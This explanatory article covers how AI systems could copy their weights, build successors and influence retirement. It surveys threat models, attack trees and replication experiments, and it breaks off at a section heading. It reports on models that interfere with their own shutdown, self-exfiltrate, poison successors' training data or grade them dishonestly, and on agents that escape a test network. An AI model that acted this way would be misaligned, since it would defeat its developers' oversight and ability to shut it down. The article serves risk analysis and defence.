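# How AI Systems Could Copy Themselves, Build Successors and Retire Older Versions: Routes and Risks

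## What counts as a copy, a successor or a retired version of an AI system?

An AI system self-replicates when it produces further working copies of itself. Researchers study this alongside two related processes, in which an AI system helps to build its successor or helps to decide which versions a company keeps running. All three happen today in ordinary, authorised forms. Engineers routinely move model files between machines, and large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next) already write code and training data for other language models, as Hintze observes in *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026). The safety concern is that these processes could also happen without permission or without anyone noticing. Air, Volkov and colleagues warn in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that an agent that spreads by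 itself has no single off switch, so stopping it requires disabling every copy.

### The parts of a running system

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers learned in training. They are stored in large but manageable files. Those of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, one of the models in the experiments of Air and colleagues, take up about 119 gigabytes. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download the weights, and anyone with the files and suitable hardware can run it. Developers also save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved state is called a checkpoint.

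Weights do nothing until an inference stack, the software and hardware that produce answers, loads them. For this Qwen model, the hardware is two high-end graphics processors, which cloud firms rent out for $5 to $8 an hour. The stack outputs only text. To act, the model needs a harness, which is code that gives it tools, a memory and a loop for taking one step after another. A model that carries out many-step tasks in a harness is an agent. The harness gives the model its prompts (standing instructions and the current task) and its memory files (notes that carry over between sessions). The agent also needs servers to run on and credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to machines and accounts. The running system may never use the training code and training data, but they largely determine what the next model will be like.

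These parts fall into four groups, or surfaces: places where an AI system can persist or spread.

| Surface | What belongs to it | What persistence or spread looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The weights file and its checkpoints | The file reaches another machine, or survives when its owner meant to delete it |
| Code | Training code, harness, inference software | One change affects every later model or agent that the code builds or runs |
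| Training data | Documents, examples, graded answers | Text from one model shapes the habits of another |
| Deployment | Servers, credentials, prompts, memory files, the settings that choose which version serves users | A version stays in service, gains machines or takes over from a rival |

The boundaries between these surfaces are slightly imprecise. Prompts are text, like training data, but they belong with deployment because they affect a model while it runs and don't change its weights. An inference stack belongs to two surfaces, since its software is code and its processors are part of the deployment.

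### Copies, successors and retirement

A copy is a second running instance with the same weights. Copying a file is easy and exact, so the copy keeps everything the model learned in training. Its behaviour can still diverge, because the same weights act differently under different instructions and with different memories. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) point out in *How to Count AIs* that someone copying an agent can therefore choose to copy the weights alone, the weights and the system prompt, or the entire conversation so far. For Air and colleagues, copying means transferring the weights, harness and prompts. In a looser sense, a copy can also be the same defining text files running on a different model.

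Some cases that look like self-copying fall outside the definition. When Air and colleagues tested Claude and GPT models, which cannot transfer their own weights, the agents installed Qwen's weights on the target machine instead. These agents spread an AI system but did not copy themselves. If an agent had moved its own weights out of its developer's control, that would have been self-exfiltration.

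A replicator is a system whose copies can make further copies, so producing one working copy is not enough to qualify. Air and colleagues counted a replication as successful once the new instance answered requests, and they tested separately whether that instance could break into another machine and set up a copy there.

A successor is a different, later model or agent that an earlier one helped to make or select. The earlier one may have written training code, produced examples or graded the candidates. How much carries over varies a great deal. In one experiment, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a very small open-weight model, as the parent. It generated text, and a new network with random starting weights learned to match its predictions on that text. This is distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. After training on 2 billion tokens (word fragments), which took about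 two days on one rented processor, the child recovered roughly a third of its parent's margin over chance on a set of benchmarks. Hintze also drilled the child on a short program for making further children, which it learned almost perfectly. This is a single generation of a tiny model, so the figures will not transfer to large ones. But they do suggest that a successor may inherit a trait nearly whole if the training targets it, while losing much of its parent's general knowledge.

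Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, produces a borderline case. The first update changes the weights, so the result is a successor by definition, but it may still be able to do nearly everything the original model could.

Retirement is the withdrawal of a version from use. The weights may survive it, and a retired model can return to service only if they do. In November 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, committed to preserving the weights of its models. Arbel and colleagues quote one of its reasons, the safety risk from models that act to avoid shutdown. Retirement also affects how AI systems spread, because it removes an alternative to the versions that remain. This is easy to overlook because retirement creates nothing. If a company runs versions A and B and withdraws A, then B handles all the traffic, much as if B had copied itself onto A's servers.

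### An ordinary AI module

An AI module is a component of a larger system that has some authority over building, choosing, launching or withdrawing models or agents. It can be simple. For example, an online shop might use a model to rank its search results. Each night, an AI module collects the day's clicks, trains the model a little further, saves several checkpoints, scores them on a test the engineers wrote, deploys the best one and deletes yesterday's version.

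In a few hours, this module has made a successor and retired a version by reading training data, running training code, producing new weights and changing the deployment. It poses little danger because it cannot alter the test, it works on one set of machines, its model can only rank products, and an engineer who dislikes the result can stop the job the next morning.

Changes to those conditions would create danger, even if the module never copied itself. If the module could edit the test, a high score would no longer measure what the engineers intended. A mild version of this problem exists from the start, because the clicks depend on what yesterday's model displayed, so each model shapes part of its successor's data. If the module also deleted every older checkpoint and backup, the engineers could not restore an earlier version after finding a fault. If they replaced the ranking model with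 an agent that had credentials to other systems, a bad promotion would do far more harm. If the module were itself a capable agent and shared its weights with one of the candidates, the engineers would have to ask whether they could trust its choice.

### Why a weights file does not reproduce

In the late 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could make another as complicated as itself, when man-made machines seemed able to produce only simpler things. His answer, as described by Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, has four parts. A constructor, A, reads a description and builds what it describes from loose parts in its surroundings. A copier, B, duplicates a description without interpreting it. A controller, C, runs A and B in the right order. The fourth part is a description of these three machines together, written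 φ(A+B+C).

To reproduce, C has B duplicate the description. C then has A build a new A+B+C from one duplicate, attaches another duplicate to the new machine and releases it. The result is a second A+B+C+φ(A+B+C), which can repeat the cycle. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Binghamton University, presents a version in which the parent keeps one more duplicate so that it can also reproduce again.

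The constructor (A) follows the description as instructions, and the copier (B) duplicates it without interpreting it. Without the copying, the description would have to contain a complete description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. *Copying versus self-construction in cellular automata* (2026) notes that a constructor with no copier can still build another constructor, but the offspring has no description to follow and so cannot build one of its own.

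A weights file corresponds to part of von Neumann's description, which can't do anything on its own. Zhang and colleagues give the example of copying a file, which requires an operating system that is not in the file. For a language-model agent, the operating system's copy function is the copier. The inference stack on the new machine acts as the constructor when it loads the weights and starts to answer. The agent is the controller, issuing the steps in order from inside its harness. The match is loose because von Neumann's description covered the whole machine, whereas a weights file contains no plan of the processors that run it.

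An agent has to get the missing parts from outside. Ready-made harnesses and inference software are free on the internet. Processors are harder to get because the agent must rent them, receive them from a person or break into a machine that has them. In some runs by Air and colleagues, the agent worked out that the model's weights were on Hugging Face, a public library of models, and downloaded them instead of sending the file it already had. Developers can close off this source by keeping their weights private. A chokepoint is a step that a route cannot avoid and at which someone can stop it. The list of missing parts is a first guide to where the chokepoints are.

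An agent with access to the file that stores its weights can copy them without being able to interpret them. The copier in von Neumann's self-reproducing machine likewise did not need to understand what it copied. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on the design of agents, mentions a difficulty with self-description, which is that a complete description of a language model would include all its weights, and the model has no access to them while it computes. Copying the file does not require such access. Training a successor requires much more, namely training code, data and a good deal of computing power.

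Hintze built a small version of the whole scheme. The description was a 1,791-byte program that constructed a new model with about 1.2 million parameters (individual weights) and trained it on the program's own text, the only thing the model learned to write. When given a fixed phrase, the new model wrote out the text, and the cycle restarted. In three successive generations, 14, 15 and 14 out of 20 of these texts were exact copies, and all the others contained fatal errors. One error changed the name the program gave its saved model, so the surrounding software never found it.

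That surrounding software ran the programs and sampled the models' text. Hintze argues that a system this dependent on help can still count as reproducing itself, because no known organism reproduces without help. A virus uses the entire machinery of its host cell, and humans need a mate and nutrients that they cannot make. This seems right, so it is more useful to ask how many of the things an AI system needs it can get without anyone's permission. Autonomous replication and adaptation is at the far end of that scale. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, uses the term for the combined ability to acquire computing resources, copy weights to new servers and adapt to challenges such as shutdown attempts.

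### Is an escaped copy the same agent?

Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher, open with an invented case in which a household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to speed up a slow internet connection, enlists some other companies' models, and ends up using a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and propose counting by goals. They define an agent as an entity, or a collection of entities, that acts to bring about a relatively coherent set of goals. Under this test, eighteen instances with one purpose might be a single agent, while two instances with different users and memories might be two agents despite having the same weights. They admit that the test is hard to apply, because parts of an agent change over time, instances appear and vanish within one task, and nobody can read goals off the weights.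 Observers must infer goals from behaviour, which can mislead.

An exfiltrated copy therefore does not necessarily count as an escape for the original. If an AI system's goal is for something to happen in the world, any copy that pursues that goal will do. But a system might also have goals that only its own actions can fulfil, just as someone who wants to climb Kilimanjaro has not done so when a friend reaches the top. Copying would not advance those goals. Similarly, a promise to archive a model's weights gives it a reason to accept shutdown only if the archived weights share its goals.

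Evidence on how models behave is limited. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research, an AI safety group, in which some models interfered with their own shutdown. Those models did so more often when they were also told in the prompt that the machine held their only copy. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. The support for this reading is thin, because it rests on one change of wording, which could alter behaviour for other reasons.

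Philosophers draw the line in other places too. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that users interact with a virtual entity tied to the memory of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or a hardware instance. Jonathan Birch, whose view Keeling and Street (2026) discuss, denies that users are interacting with any continuous entity that has a mind, because several model instances may serve one conversation. Defenders don't need to settle this question to contain a system, because every machine that runs the weights can do harm and they have to find each one, however many agents there are. The number of agents matters more for predicting what copies will do for one another and for deciding who is liable.

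### Where spread comes from

People may release a replicator on purpose. Worms, malicious programs that spread from machine to machine, are already common. Air and colleagues expect both criminals and state-aligned groups to see uses for worms that contain a language model.

A system might also spread without being instructed to. This is harder for a model whose weights are private, because it would first have to extract or recreate them.

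Drift is change or spread that nobody intends. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, use "misevolution" for agents that pick up unsafe shortcuts as their memory grows, or that create and reuse harmful tools. In a clearer case, Hintze let small models alter their own weights at random each time they copied themselves. In twelve populations, the line of code that made the alterations ended up disabled. No one had asked for that, and the models were far too simple to plan it. Copies that stopped mutating took over because they never produced broken offspring. (Biologists would call this selection and keep "drift" for random change, but the important point for control is that nobody chose it.) The online shop's nightly module could drift in the same way if its test rewarded something the engineers had not intended.

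These cases differ in what they require of the AI system. Capability is whether a system can do something if it tries, and propensity is whether it tries. When a person releases a replicator, the system needs only capability because the person supplies the intention. Spread on a system's own initiative requires both. Drift requires no attempt, only a process that keeps some versions and discards others. Air and colleagues told their agents to replicate, so they measured only capability. A system can have high capability but low propensity. They cite the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, whose measure of self-replication capability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, while the institute reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

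## How do analysts map the routes by which an AI system could spread?

Analysts map these routes with threat modelling, a method from computer security for anticipating how a system could go wrong. The *Threat Modeling Manifesto*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, lists four questions for a team to ask: what it is working on, what can go wrong, what it will do about that, and whether it did a good enough job.

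Analysts spend most of their effort working out what can go wrong. Suppose a company keeps the weights of a private model on a storage server. The analyst identifies what needs protection, here the weights file, and who might want it, such as a thief outside the company. The thief needs an entry point, such as an engineer's stolen password. Some preconditions must also hold: the password has to open the storage server, and the network has to let a very large file leave. The outgoing connection is a chokepoint because every theft over the network has to use it. A thief who walks out with a disk bypasses it, however, so a step is a chokepoint only for the routes the analyst has thought of.

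### When the AI system may be the actor

An AI agent that works inside a company already has some access to its systems, so its possible entry points depend largely on its permissions. Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, describe how Google DeepMind treats its internal agents as potential insider threats, like employees who might misuse their access. Their team breaks possible attacks into small steps, building on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the tactics that real attackers use. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview had the opportunity to perform most of the harmful actions under study, so Anthropic could not rule out any route on the basis of limited access alone.

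Anthropic estimates both the chance that a model attempts a harmful action and the chance that the attempt succeeds despite monitoring and security. It estimates the first because nobody knows whether a model would try, whereas analysts usually assume that a human thief would. The two estimates correspond roughly to propensity and capability, although success also depends on how good the defences are.

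The actor in a threat model need not be hostile. Google DeepMind's researchers analysed a million tasks by coding agents and found that most of the events their monitor flagged came from agents misreading instructions or being overeager to finish. A threat model that assumes a scheming agent would fit those events badly. Anthropic's threat model covers harm that a model causes as a side effect of misbehaving, but excludes honest mistakes and deliberate misuse by people. That scope is reasonable for a report on misaligned models (those whose behaviour departs from what their developers want), but too narrow for a study of how AI systems spread, which also has to cover deliberate release and drift.

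### Four surfaces and three operations

An analyst needs a list of places to look before drawing routes. The grid below lists the four surfaces against three operations, with an example and its main precondition in each cell. Unmarked cells describe things AI systems already do, either with permission or in experiments. Cells marked "speculative" rest on reasoning alone, and cells marked "empty" are excluded by the definitions.

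| Surface | Copy | Make a successor | Retire a version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | An agent sends its weights file to another machine. It needs read access to the file and processors that can run it. | An AI module trains a model further and saves a new checkpoint. It needs the old weights and training hardware. | An AI module deletes an old checkpoint. It needs permission to delete, and the loss is final only if the backups go too. |
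| Code | An agent writes a script that launches more instances of its own model. The script needs permission to run and spare processors. | An agent writes part of the training code for the next model. The change has to pass review. | **Speculative.** An agent alters the inference software so that an older model no longer loads. This works only if nobody tests the older model. |
| Training data | **Empty.** A model trained on another's outputs is a successor. To count as a copy, it would need exactly the same weights. | A model writes examples for the next model's training. The examples have to survive filtering. | **Speculative.** A model plants bad examples in a rival's training data, and engineers withdraw the rival when its scores fall. They must fail to trace the cause. |
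| Deployment | An agent starts another instance of itself on its owner's servers. Its credentials have to cover new machines. | An AI module scores several candidates and puts one into service. It needs authority over the version setting. | An AI module sends all users to version B, leaving version A idle. It needs control of the traffic settings. |

Deployment also includes the looser kind of copying, in which a different model runs with the same defining text files. This mainly requires the receiving system to load those files as instructions.

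A real route usually crosses several cells. For example, an agent might use its credentials to reach the file containing its weights, send the file out, and then start an instance on somebody else's server. This route goes from deployment to weights and back to deployment.

Some preconditions appear in more than one cell. For example, unreviewed changes allow several routes in the code and training-data rows, so careful review would guard against more than one of them. The retirement column has the least evidence. Two of its cells are speculative, and the other two describe routine maintenance whose danger depends on who or what makes the decision.

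### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) introduced many programmers to a way of diagramming the routes to an attacker's goal. The goal sits at the top, and the ways of reaching it branch out below. To open a safe, an attacker can pick the lock, cut the door, learn the combination or arrange a faulty installation. Any one of these is enough, so they meet at an OR node. Learning the combination by eavesdropping requires both that the owner say it aloud and that the attacker be listening, so those two conditions meet at an AND node.

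The analyst then gives each lowest branch a value and works upwards. If the values are costs, an AND node costs the sum of its branches and an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch. Schneier's tree for PGP, an email encryption program, shows why this is useful. Users worried about the length of their encryption keys, but longer keys would barely have helped because an attacker could more easily record what users typed or photograph the screen.

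Probabilities follow different rules. Take the goal of running a private model outside its developer's control, and suppose that the agent tries. These numbers are invented. The agent has a 0.5 chance of reaching the weights file. If it does, it has a 0.4 chance of getting the file past the network limits. If that works too, it has a 0.5 chance of starting the model on an outside machine. The chance of completing the route is

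P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.10.

Each number after the first is a conditional probability, meaning the chance that a step works if the earlier steps worked. A second route, in which the agent persuades an engineer to carry the file out on a disk, might have an overall chance of 0.05. If the routes are independent, so that the outcome of one does not change the chance of the other succeeding, both fail with probability 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 1 − 0.855 = 0.145, or 14.5 per cent. These figures apply only if the agent makes an attempt. If it had only a one-in-ten chance of trying, the 14.5 per cent would drop to 1.45 per cent.

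The independence assumption fails when routes share a step. Suppose the engineer cannot get at the file until the agent has reached it and left it in a shared folder. Both routes then depend on the same first step, which has a 0.5 chance of success. Once the agent has the file, the network route has a 0.20 chance and the engineer route a 0.10 chance, so the total is 0.5 × (1 − 0.80 × 0.90) = 0.14, close to the 14.5 per cent for independent routes. But for twenty routes at 0.10 each, the independent formula gives 88 per cent. If all twenty share the first step, the total is 49 per cent, and adding more routes can never raise it above 50. Blocking the shared step stops every route, while blocking network access in the original example would have left the engineer's 5 per cent untouched.

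Multiplying failure probabilities can also understate the risk when one cause can disable several safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a case from Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. On the platforms where outside contractors rate the company's models, a software setting intended for internal use switched off both the filter that blocks help with biological weapons and the logging of the same traffic. An analyst who gave each a one-in-ten chance of failing and multiplied would have put the chance of losing both at one in a hundred, when the shared setting would have made it one in ten.

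### Finding chokepoints without probabilities

An analyst can look for chokepoints without numbers. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, does this for a malicious rule that lies dormant in many AI agents until a signal sets it off. Six conditions form a common core: the rule is present, it survives until needed, something triggers it, the agent has authority to act, a valuable target is within reach, and recovery fails.

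The attack must also reach many agents, and Matsuoka allows three ways for that to happen. A widely used model or add-on can carry the rule from its release (I), or somebody can plant it in agents' memory or settings afterwards (S). Both of these also require a broadcast trigger (T). Alternatively, infected agents can pass the attack to their peers (P), with no broadcast. The whole attack is then

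C and [(I and T) or (S and T) or P].

A minimal cut set is a group of conditions whose removal blocks every route, but leaving any one of them in place would keep a route open. Removing any one of the six core conditions is enough. If defenders cannot do that, they can remove T and P together, or I, S and P together. Scanning models before release removes only I, which leaves planted rules and infected peers. Finding minimal cut sets is a more exact way to search for chokepoints, and it explains why a sensible-looking control may achieve little by itself. Matsuoka does not multiply probabilities along these routes, because the available studies used incompatible scales and test environments.

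The same paper's rule about evidence also applies to the grid. Experiments showing that each step of a route is possible do not show that anyone has completed the route, or that each step would stay as likely when combined with the others. Matsuoka found no public case, up to 5 August 2026, of the full dormant-rule attack.

### What published schemes include and omit

Researchers began by listing capabilities. In *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) named nine dangerous ones, including "self-proliferation". They described a model that could break out of its local environment, exploit gaps in monitoring, find ways to take its own code and weights, earn money, buy cloud computing with it and run many other AI systems. RepliBench, a later set of tests by Black, Stickland and colleagues, reduced this to four parts: obtaining resources, exfiltrating weights,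 replicating onto new hardware and persisting there. These follow in sequence, which makes them easier to place on an attack tree.

Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory define self-replication more strictly, as a model deploying a complete, functional replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The agents that installed another company's model in the tests by Air and colleagues did not meet this definition, although they showed part of what the 2023 description covers. The difference matters a great deal to someone asking whether a particular model can preserve itself, though little to someone defending the server.

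Both schemes put building successors in another category. Shevlane and colleagues list "AI development" separately, and the Shanghai report has a heading for uncontrolled AI research. Separate categories suit testing because the skills differ, but they make it easy to miss a route that begins with a code change and ends with a new model in service. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (Kumarage, Bauer and colleagues, 2026) connects more of these steps. Its taxonomy divides strategic misbehaviour into seven categories and 20 subcategories. Four of the subcategories concern successors: a model might poison future training data, give dishonest verdicts when it evaluates its successor, steer design decisions so that its goals persist, or replace the successor with a copy of itself.

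Their definition of replacement also includes sabotaging a successor's launch and making it look inferior, so it extends to the retirement column of the grid. None of the other schemes has a separate category for an AI system's influence over retirement. Matsuoka comes closest by making failed recovery a condition of the attack, since recovery may depend on an earlier version.

Kumarage and colleagues define most of this misbehaviour by its purpose. In their definition of data poisoning, for example, a model corrupts data "with the intent" that later training will use it. They acknowledge that they cannot tell from their tests whether a model is following an intentional strategy or a learned association. Their definitions also exclude drift, which the Shanghai report's "misevolution" category partly covers.

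*PropensityBench* (2025) takes its categories from biology. It lists seven capabilities for self-proliferation, ranging from self-understanding to survival and preserving a legacy. The analogy may suggest behaviours that engineers would not otherwise test for, but it does little to help them find the file, permission or server where they could intervene.

Anthropic's lists are more useful for that purpose because they name routes. In February 2026 Anthropic listed eight, plus an entry for others. Four of them match the surfaces used here: hidden flaws in code that help future models, poisoned training data, self-exfiltration of weights, and a persistent unauthorised deployment inside the company. Its April update on Mythos Preview kept six of the eight and dropped the two about sabotage inside other AI developers and inside governments. The company had released that model to only a few customers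 and left external use out of the assessment. A list of routes depends on who has access to the model, so a wider release can quickly make it out of date.

Shevlane and colleagues also left out structural risks, which depend heavily on social, political and economic forces. This was sensible, because testing a model reveals little about those forces. But a company might let an AI module decide which versions to retire because its competitors have done so and it has to keep up, and no test of the module would detect that pressure.

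### How far to trust the method

If analysts forget a route, their calculation treats its probability as zero. If the invented example had a third independent route with a 20 per cent chance, the true total would be 31.6 per cent instead of 14.5. Schneier recommended asking other people to add to an attack tree, possibly over several months, and accepted that everyone might still miss an attack.

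Anthropic missed one route in its February report. It did not consider the risk from its contractor platforms, where filters had been off since May 2025 and about 50,000 people had access. The company later corrected its February rating from "very low" to "low". It found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts its staff reviewed, but said the discovery made other unknown gaps of this kind more likely.

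Anthropic's August report includes a separate term for misalignment harm through routes not on its list, and rates it low. *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the argument for that rating as little more than an assurance that the company tried its best to think of routes. The criticism is fair, though it's hard to see what a much stronger argument would look like. Giving unknown routes their own term at least prevents an analyst from treating their risk as zero without saying so.

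The probabilities are often guesses, and their errors compound. If each of the three steps in the example were one and a half times as likely as the analyst thought, the route's chance would be 34 per cent instead of 10. The number of steps matters too. Ten steps at 80 per cent each leave a chance of only 11 per cent, so an analyst can make almost any route look remote by dividing it into enough steps and forgetting that each step's probability should assume the earlier steps succeeded. An agent skilled enough to get through the first five steps will probably find the sixth easier than an average agent would. The arithmetic is therefore more reliable for comparing two defences on the same tree than for estimating how likely an escape is.

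An adversary also responds to defences. In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. Paying that person a higher salary raises the bribe needed to $80,000, but the attacker then switches to threats, which cost $60,000. The defence therefore raises the attacker's cost by $40,000, even though the bribe rises by $60,000.

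AI agents can also switch routes. Matsuoka describes an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI models, assigned hacking challenges, left their test network through a previously unknown flaw and broke into systems at Hugging Face. The Hugging Face intrusion involved about 17,600 actions, and no human directed the individual steps. When one communication channel failed, the agent used another. The models did not copy themselves, but an analyst who assumed they had only one channel would have badly underestimated their chances.

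Repeated attempts also raise the odds of success. Ten independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, give a 65 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. More attempts also give defenders more chances to notice, and Anthropic relies partly on this. It argues that a misbehaving model would probably make several attempts, that monitors would see many of them, and that staff would then step in. As the LessWrong post notes, this argument covers only reversible harms, and Anthropic treats self-exfiltration separately, as irreversible. If the first successful attempt puts a copy beyond the developer's reach, detecting later attempts does little to help.

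An attack tree ends when the attacker reaches the goal. Analysts ordinarily then multiply the probability of that event by a fixed loss, which works fairly well for a safe holding a known sum. With an AI system that copies itself, the loss depends on what the first copy does next. That copy does not need to reach the developer's storage server or get past its network again, so making the second copy may be far easier than making the first. Matsuoka uses a separate calculation for this stage, based on how many further agents each compromised one reaches before someone removes it. A company that sets its acceptable level of risk from the tree alone would leave out any damage from this later spread.

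## Can an AI system copy its own weights to another machine?

An agent running on an open-weight model can copy its own weights to another machine if that machine is easy to enter. In several experiments since late 2024, such agents copied their own weights and started a second working instance. These results don't extend to private models, because the Claude and GPT agents that took part copied Qwen's weights, not their own.

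### The stages of a copy

An agent that copies itself goes through six stages. It must first reach another machine over a network. It must then gain access to that machine by using an account someone provides, renting a server or breaking in. Next, it transfers its weights or has the new machine download the same weights from a public repository. It installs the inference stack, whose components must be compatible with one another and with the machine's processors. It then starts the model and its harness. Finally, it sends the copy a question and checks for an answer.

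Copying requires hacking mainly at the second stage, and only if nobody has given the agent access. The rest is routine work for anyone who runs servers, and an agent can fail at it because of ordinary problems such as a full disk, a missing software package or a file transfer that times out. Developers want their models to be good at this work, so they can hardly avoid improving most of the skills needed for copying.

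The copy must also be independent of the original. If only the harness moves and still sends requests to the developer's servers, the developer can stop both instances by cutting off access.

### How size protects the largest models

To find the size of a weights file, multiply the number of parameters by the number of bytes that each one takes up:

file size = parameters × bytes per parameter.

Developers often store each parameter in two bytes. They can round the numbers to fit into one byte or half a byte, which shrinks the file but somewhat reduces the model's quality. A model with 27 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 54 gigabytes, or 432 gigabits at eight bits per byte. A connection of one gigabit per second can transfer it in 432 seconds, or about seven minutes. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 gigabytes and needs about 2.2 hours at the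 same speed.

| Parameters | Bytes per parameter | File size | Time at 1 gigabit a second | 80 GB processors that can just hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion | 2 | 54 GB | 7 minutes | 1 |
| 122 billion | about 1 | 119 GB | 16 minutes | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 2.2 hours | 13 |

Transfer time alone is weak protection, since two hours is not long for an agent that nobody is watching. It matters more if a company limits the speed of outgoing traffic. At 10 megabits a second, a hundredth of the speed in the table, the smallest file takes 12 hours to transfer and the largest takes more than nine days.

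Large transfers are also easier to notice. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, cybersecurity experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. The traffic would stand out less at firms that build or run AI models, which, as Air and colleagues point out, move files of this size all the time.

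Hardware is probably the bigger obstacle. The 27-billion-parameter model fits on a single processor, which cloud firms rent for $1 to $2 an hour. The trillion-parameter model needs at least 13 processors of the same kind, plus extra memory to work in, and the agent has to make them run as one system. That leaves far fewer machines it could copy the model to. One expert quoted by Live Science concludes that a model as powerful as Claude Mythos could not feasibly replicate at present. That seems right for most servers on the internet, but less so for a data centre full of suitable processors.

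An agent running on a large model might avoid the problem by installing a smaller model in its place or distilling itself into one. But the result would be a different model or a successor, and probably less capable.

### From 2023 to 2025: tests that supplied the access

In the first systematic tests, agents were far from able to copy themselves in the real world. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four simple agents, three on versions of GPT-4 and one on Claude, and gave each 12 tasks. The work came from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities.

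Their target was autonomous replication and adaptation, which they defined to include an agent making money and improving its own weights and harness, but not stealing the weights from the developer. They excluded theft because they wanted a threshold that would still be informative if the weights had already leaked and might be readily available to an agent.

The tasks were meant to be easier than a real attempt at self-copying. The simplest was to search a file system for a password, and among the hardest was to retrain an open model to handle longer texts. One task, which covered several stages of a copy, was to install GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, on a rented server, using a cloud account that the researchers supplied. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often produced sensible plans and carried out individual steps, but consistently failed to overcome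 difficulties in longer tasks. One agent, for example, researched a stranger who had the same name as the person in its instructions.

If an agent refused a task, the human overseers replaced its refusal with a statement that it would make a plan, and then let it continue, because they were measuring ability. Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results could not rule out success by agents in the near future, since better harnesses or further training might bring out abilities that their simple agents did not show.

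A year later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that agents could copy themselves. They told two agents to replicate themselves and gave them no further help. The agent running on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 succeeded in 5 of 10 trials, and the one running on Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 succeeded in 9 of 10.

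These trials took place on one machine, so the agents did not have to gain access to another or send anything over a network. The team had first used two connected machines, with versions of the models that take up half a byte per parameter, and an agent did copy itself from one machine to the other. They then moved to a single isolated machine for safety. Ten trials are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. By a standard calculation, 5 successes in 10 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 24 to 76 per cent.

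The failures show why the last stage should be to check that the copy responds. In some trials, the Llama agent did not work out that a copy needs its own running model. It got stuck on a copy that did not respond, or started a dummy server in place of the model. In another failed trial, an agent suspected that two programs were in conflict and shut down the one running its own model, which ended the attempt.

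*Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, a forum post about the study, notes that the agents did not meet METR's threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation, although they copied their weights and harness and adjusted to errors. This is a fair reading, since the agents never had to find money or machines.

In the group's second, broader study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models, with ten trials each. Each agent started in one container, an isolated environment that behaves much like a separate machine, and this time had to set itself up in a separate one on the same physical server. To get the second container, it had to log in to a service modelled on Google's cloud platform, using login details from its instructions. The researchers also left some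 necessary software off the list of requirements, so the agent had to notice what was missing. Larger models had two hours and smaller ones 40 minutes, to represent the time before a human supervisor might notice.

Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once. The best two, with 123 billion and 32 billion parameters, each succeeded in 70 per cent of trials, so size mattered less than one might expect. A 14-billion-parameter model, small enough for a good personal computer, succeeded in 30 per cent. Success rose with general ability, and its correlation with scores on a broad benchmark of language-model skills was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect match.

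Pan and colleagues argue that OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported much weaker results for their own models, had not brought out the models' full abilities. The Fudan team's more detailed planning instructions may well have helped, but the tests also differed. The companies' tests included obtaining resources through a cloud account or a Bitcoin wallet, and had agents install Mistral-7B, a small open model. The Fudan agents received their login details and copied themselves. A model could therefore do badly on the companies' tests and well on Fudan's.

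RepliBench covers more of the route but splits it into separate tasks. Air and colleagues report that the best model tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families. A task counts as solved if any of ten attempts works. If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds only 7 per cent of the time will score just above 50 per cent. The score therefore overstates an agent's chances if its first failure would alert somebody.

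The rise from 5 to 60 per cent that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measured between 2023 and 2025 comes from 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) lists tasks such as passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and less well at copying themselves onto the new machines and keeping access to them. AISI judged that models were still unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in sequence without being noticed.

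### A test that included the break-in

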